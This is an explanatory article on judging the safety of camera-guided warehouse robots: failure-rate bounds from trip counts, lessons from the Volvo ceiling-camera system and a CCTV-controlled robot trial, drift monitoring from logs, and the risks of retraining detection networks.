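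At 130 trips a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 trips means a failure about every eight days. That may be tolerable if the vehicle stops unnecessarily, but not if it hits somebody.

#### What counts as a trial

A vehicle that covers a 150 m route at 1.5 m/s and takes ten images a second records 1,000 images per trip. Three trips would yield 3,000 images but far fewer than 3,000 independent trials, because misses in successive images tend to share a cause. If there was no cardboard on the floor that day, the images can't be used to test whether the detector can find it.

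Even whole trips are not fully independent, because trips in the same season share similar conditions. Twenty-three days in June include no low winter sun and no padded coats. A trip also tests the vehicle's response to a hazard only if that hazard occurs. If somebody stands by the sunlit dock door on only 2% of the trips, 3,000 trips include 60 such encounters, and the bound for that situation is 3/60, or 5%. Staging the encounter with a dummy is much faster than waiting for it, but the testers need to vary the clothing, the posture and the time of day.

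The trip count starts again after a change that could affect the result. If a supplier releases an update every month, with 22 working days between releases, each version runs for 2,860 trips and the count never reaches 3,000.

### Almost a year at Volvo

The ceiling-camera system at the Volvo Trucks plant in Gothenburg has one of the longer published records. By the time of his thesis in September 2025, Brorsson could report that it had been delivering material for almost a year, with six robots, fifteen cameras, a 150 m drive and up to 130 tasks a day. Each cycle took about seven minutes. (Brorsson and colleagues mention three robots instead of six in one passage, which would double the number of trips per robot.)

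Each robot has a short-range radar and a contact bumper that trigger emergency braking independently of the ceiling cameras. They make up for the cameras' unreliable view of the area right around a vehicle, but the radar may also miss the small or floor-coloured objects that the cameras have trouble with. A flat sheet of cardboard, for example, may return little signal to the radar and pass under the bumper. Anyone copying the design would have to test both the cameras and the emergency braking with such objects.

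The year in service shows that the system can do useful work among forklifts and pedestrians, but its safety is much harder to judge. At 130 tasks a day for 220 working days, the robots would have made 28,600 trips. If none had failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 9,500 trips, or one failure every 73 working days. But the published evaluation doesn't report how many collisions, emergency stops or missed obstacles there were, so we can't calculate the actual bound.

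It does include a user study of four operators and four truck drivers, who judged safety unsatisfactory overall. The drivers complained of poor visibility, collision risks and unclear robot status. The operators generally felt safe but doubted whether the robots could detect obstacles such as forklifts. Some robots also blocked the way and caused deadlocks. Eight interviews can't produce a failure rate, but they show that a system can run for months while the people beside it doubt its safety.

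Because the robots wait at obstacles, workers at the plant have to keep the paths clear. The better they do this, the fewer obstacles the cameras have to detect on each trip, and the weaker a year without incidents is as evidence of reliable detection.

### 45 minutes with security cameras

Robinson, Ramtoula and colleagues (2026) went further in *Multi-Robot Planning and Control from CCTV Camera Networks in a Real Warehouse*, removing the sensors from four different robots. Thirty cameras over six aisles, each about 27 m long, provided all the images, and a single computer steered the robots over Wi-Fi. In the final 45-minute test, the robots completed 76 missions and covered 1.3 km. The Volvo robots cover 15 times that distance in a day at full capacity.

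People had to step in four times. At minutes 10 and 17, control faults caused a robot to collide with something after it failed to follow a tight curve. At minute 37, the detector briefly mistook one robot for another. At minute 41, a robot crossed a part of the image with few training examples, and the estimate of its direction became erratic. In both perception faults, the software stopped the robot, as it should, because it had received no valid position in time.

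Robinson and colleagues say that all four interventions would be easy to avoid in production. After the second collision, they adjusted the controller for the curve, and the fault did not return. But only 28 minutes were left, or roughly 47 missions if they were evenly spaced. Even with no repeat in 47 missions, the results are compatible with a fault rate of up to 6%. The adjustment also means the missions before and after minute 17 tested different systems.

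The test area had robots but no people, so the trial provides no evidence about detecting people. The researchers marked the drivable floor in each camera's image once, at installation, and the detector they describe recognises only the robots. If somebody left a pallet in an aisle afterwards, this design would not add it to the map.

The system is easy to install because nobody has to measure the camera positions. Its networks learn how large and how fast each robot appears in each camera's view. The researchers recorded the training data in one aisle and reused the results in the other five, where they had mounted the cameras in the same places by eye. This saved a lot of work, but it makes the system depend on every camera's angle, and the researchers note that warehouse cameras get replaced or knocked out of alignment. A robot with a new cover would also need testing, since the detector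 tells the robots apart by appearance.

The two reports are useful for learning what kinds of failure to expect, because they come from real buildings and describe faults openly. A buyer cannot estimate from either how often a rare failure happens, because one covers too few trips and the other covers many trips but gives no count of failures.

### Logs that reveal drift

Some changes are unplanned, such as dust collecting on lenses, floor markings wearing off, and pallets gradually encroaching on the aisle. The vehicle's logs can show these changes if each entry includes the location, the time, the software version and a few seconds of images.

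The obvious first check is how often the vehicle stops, measured per pass at each location because a busier day brings more stops anyway. If the rate doubles at dock 3 and stays level elsewhere, somebody should inspect dock 3. A falling rate needs the same attention, because fewer stops after an update may mean fewer false alarms or more missed obstacles. To help tell which, staff can put the same black carton in the same place every week and record the distance at which the vehicle detects it.

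**Manual overrides** are valuable because a person has already judged that something was wrong. A button on the handle of the Volvo robots switches them to manual control, and they then return to their route on their own. If staff push a vehicle around the same corner three times in a morning, the cause is probably at that corner.

**Position corrections** are the jumps in the estimated position when the vehicle reads a floor code or another fixed marker. Their pattern narrows down the cause:

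- If they grow from 1 cm to 4 cm for all vehicles in one aisle, the landmarks or a marker there have probably moved.
- If they grow for one vehicle everywhere, its wheels are worn or its camera is out of place.
- If they grow for the whole fleet on the same day, the likely cause is an update to the software or the shared map.

Near misses are hard to collect because people have to notice them and write them down. One type can be recorded automatically, when the safety scanner stops the vehicle for an object on floor that the camera software had marked as free. Each such stop reveals a camera error. At Volvo, radar braking where the cameras' map showed free floor would serve the same purpose.

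#### When few failures are on record

A site may report only two failures a year because its vehicle works very well or because many failures go unreported. If the camera misses an object and the vehicle passes it with 20 cm to spare, the miss may go unnoticed. If the scanner stops the vehicle in time, the log may show only an ordinary safety stop, with nothing about the camera.

Comparing two sources gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose drivers report 12 near misses in a month, an engineer finds 20 in the logs, and 4 are on both lists. The drivers reported 4 of the engineer's 20, or one in five. If they reported one in five of all near misses, there were 12 × 5 = 60, although the two lists together contain only 28. This assumes that the two lists are independent. If both tend to include the most dramatic incidents, the true number is higher than 60.

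A manager who rewards low numbers of near-miss reports can make this worse. Reports usually go up when a site starts to take near misses seriously, and for the first few months that is a good sign.

### Retraining on new images

The logs also supply images for improving the network. Brorsson considers continuous monitoring and periodic retraining often necessary in surroundings that change. But retraining adjusts the same numbers that the network uses for everything else. If the training images show only the new black film, the network may get worse at detecting people in dim aisles, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

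An overall score can hide it. Suppose that a test set contains 1,000 people, 200 of them beside pallets in black film.

| | People beside black film | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network finds | 140 of 200 | 784 of 800 | 924 (92.4%) |
| Retrained network finds | 190 of 200 | 752 of 800 | 942 (94.2%) |

The vehicle now misses 18 fewer people in total, but the number it misses away from the film has tripled from 16 to 48. If it does most of its work away from the film, it is now more dangerous than before.

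The usual precaution is to mix old images with the new ones during training, including enough from every condition in the record. This reduces forgetting but does not rule it out, so the retrained network must also meet the same limits for each condition on the acceptance test images. When the warehouse changes, testers add new images to this test set and keep the old ones as long as the conditions they show can still occur.

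Developers often choose new images on which the network was least certain, which makes good use of the labellers' time but leaves out objects that the network missed with complete confidence. Some of those objects appear in images from moments when the scanner stopped the vehicle on floor that the network had marked as free. Robinson and colleagues suggest collecting images continually while the robots do useful work, which would also cover places that a special recording session misses. Workers appear in many of these images, so the site must decide how long to keep the images and who may look at them.

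Before the retrained network controls the vehicle, it can run alongside the old one for a week, processing the same live images. Engineers then review the cases where the two disagree. This is safer than switching over at once, but it has the same limit as replay because the old network still determines where the vehicle goes and what the camera captures.

Brorsson and colleagues warn that training on new data can compromise certified performance, so each release needs rigorous and costly verification. A warehouse therefore has good reason to collect several months of new images and retrain once, unless the logs show a fault that can't wait. Closing the aisle or going back to the old film is often a quicker fix for an urgent fault than training a new network, and it leaves the existing test results valid.
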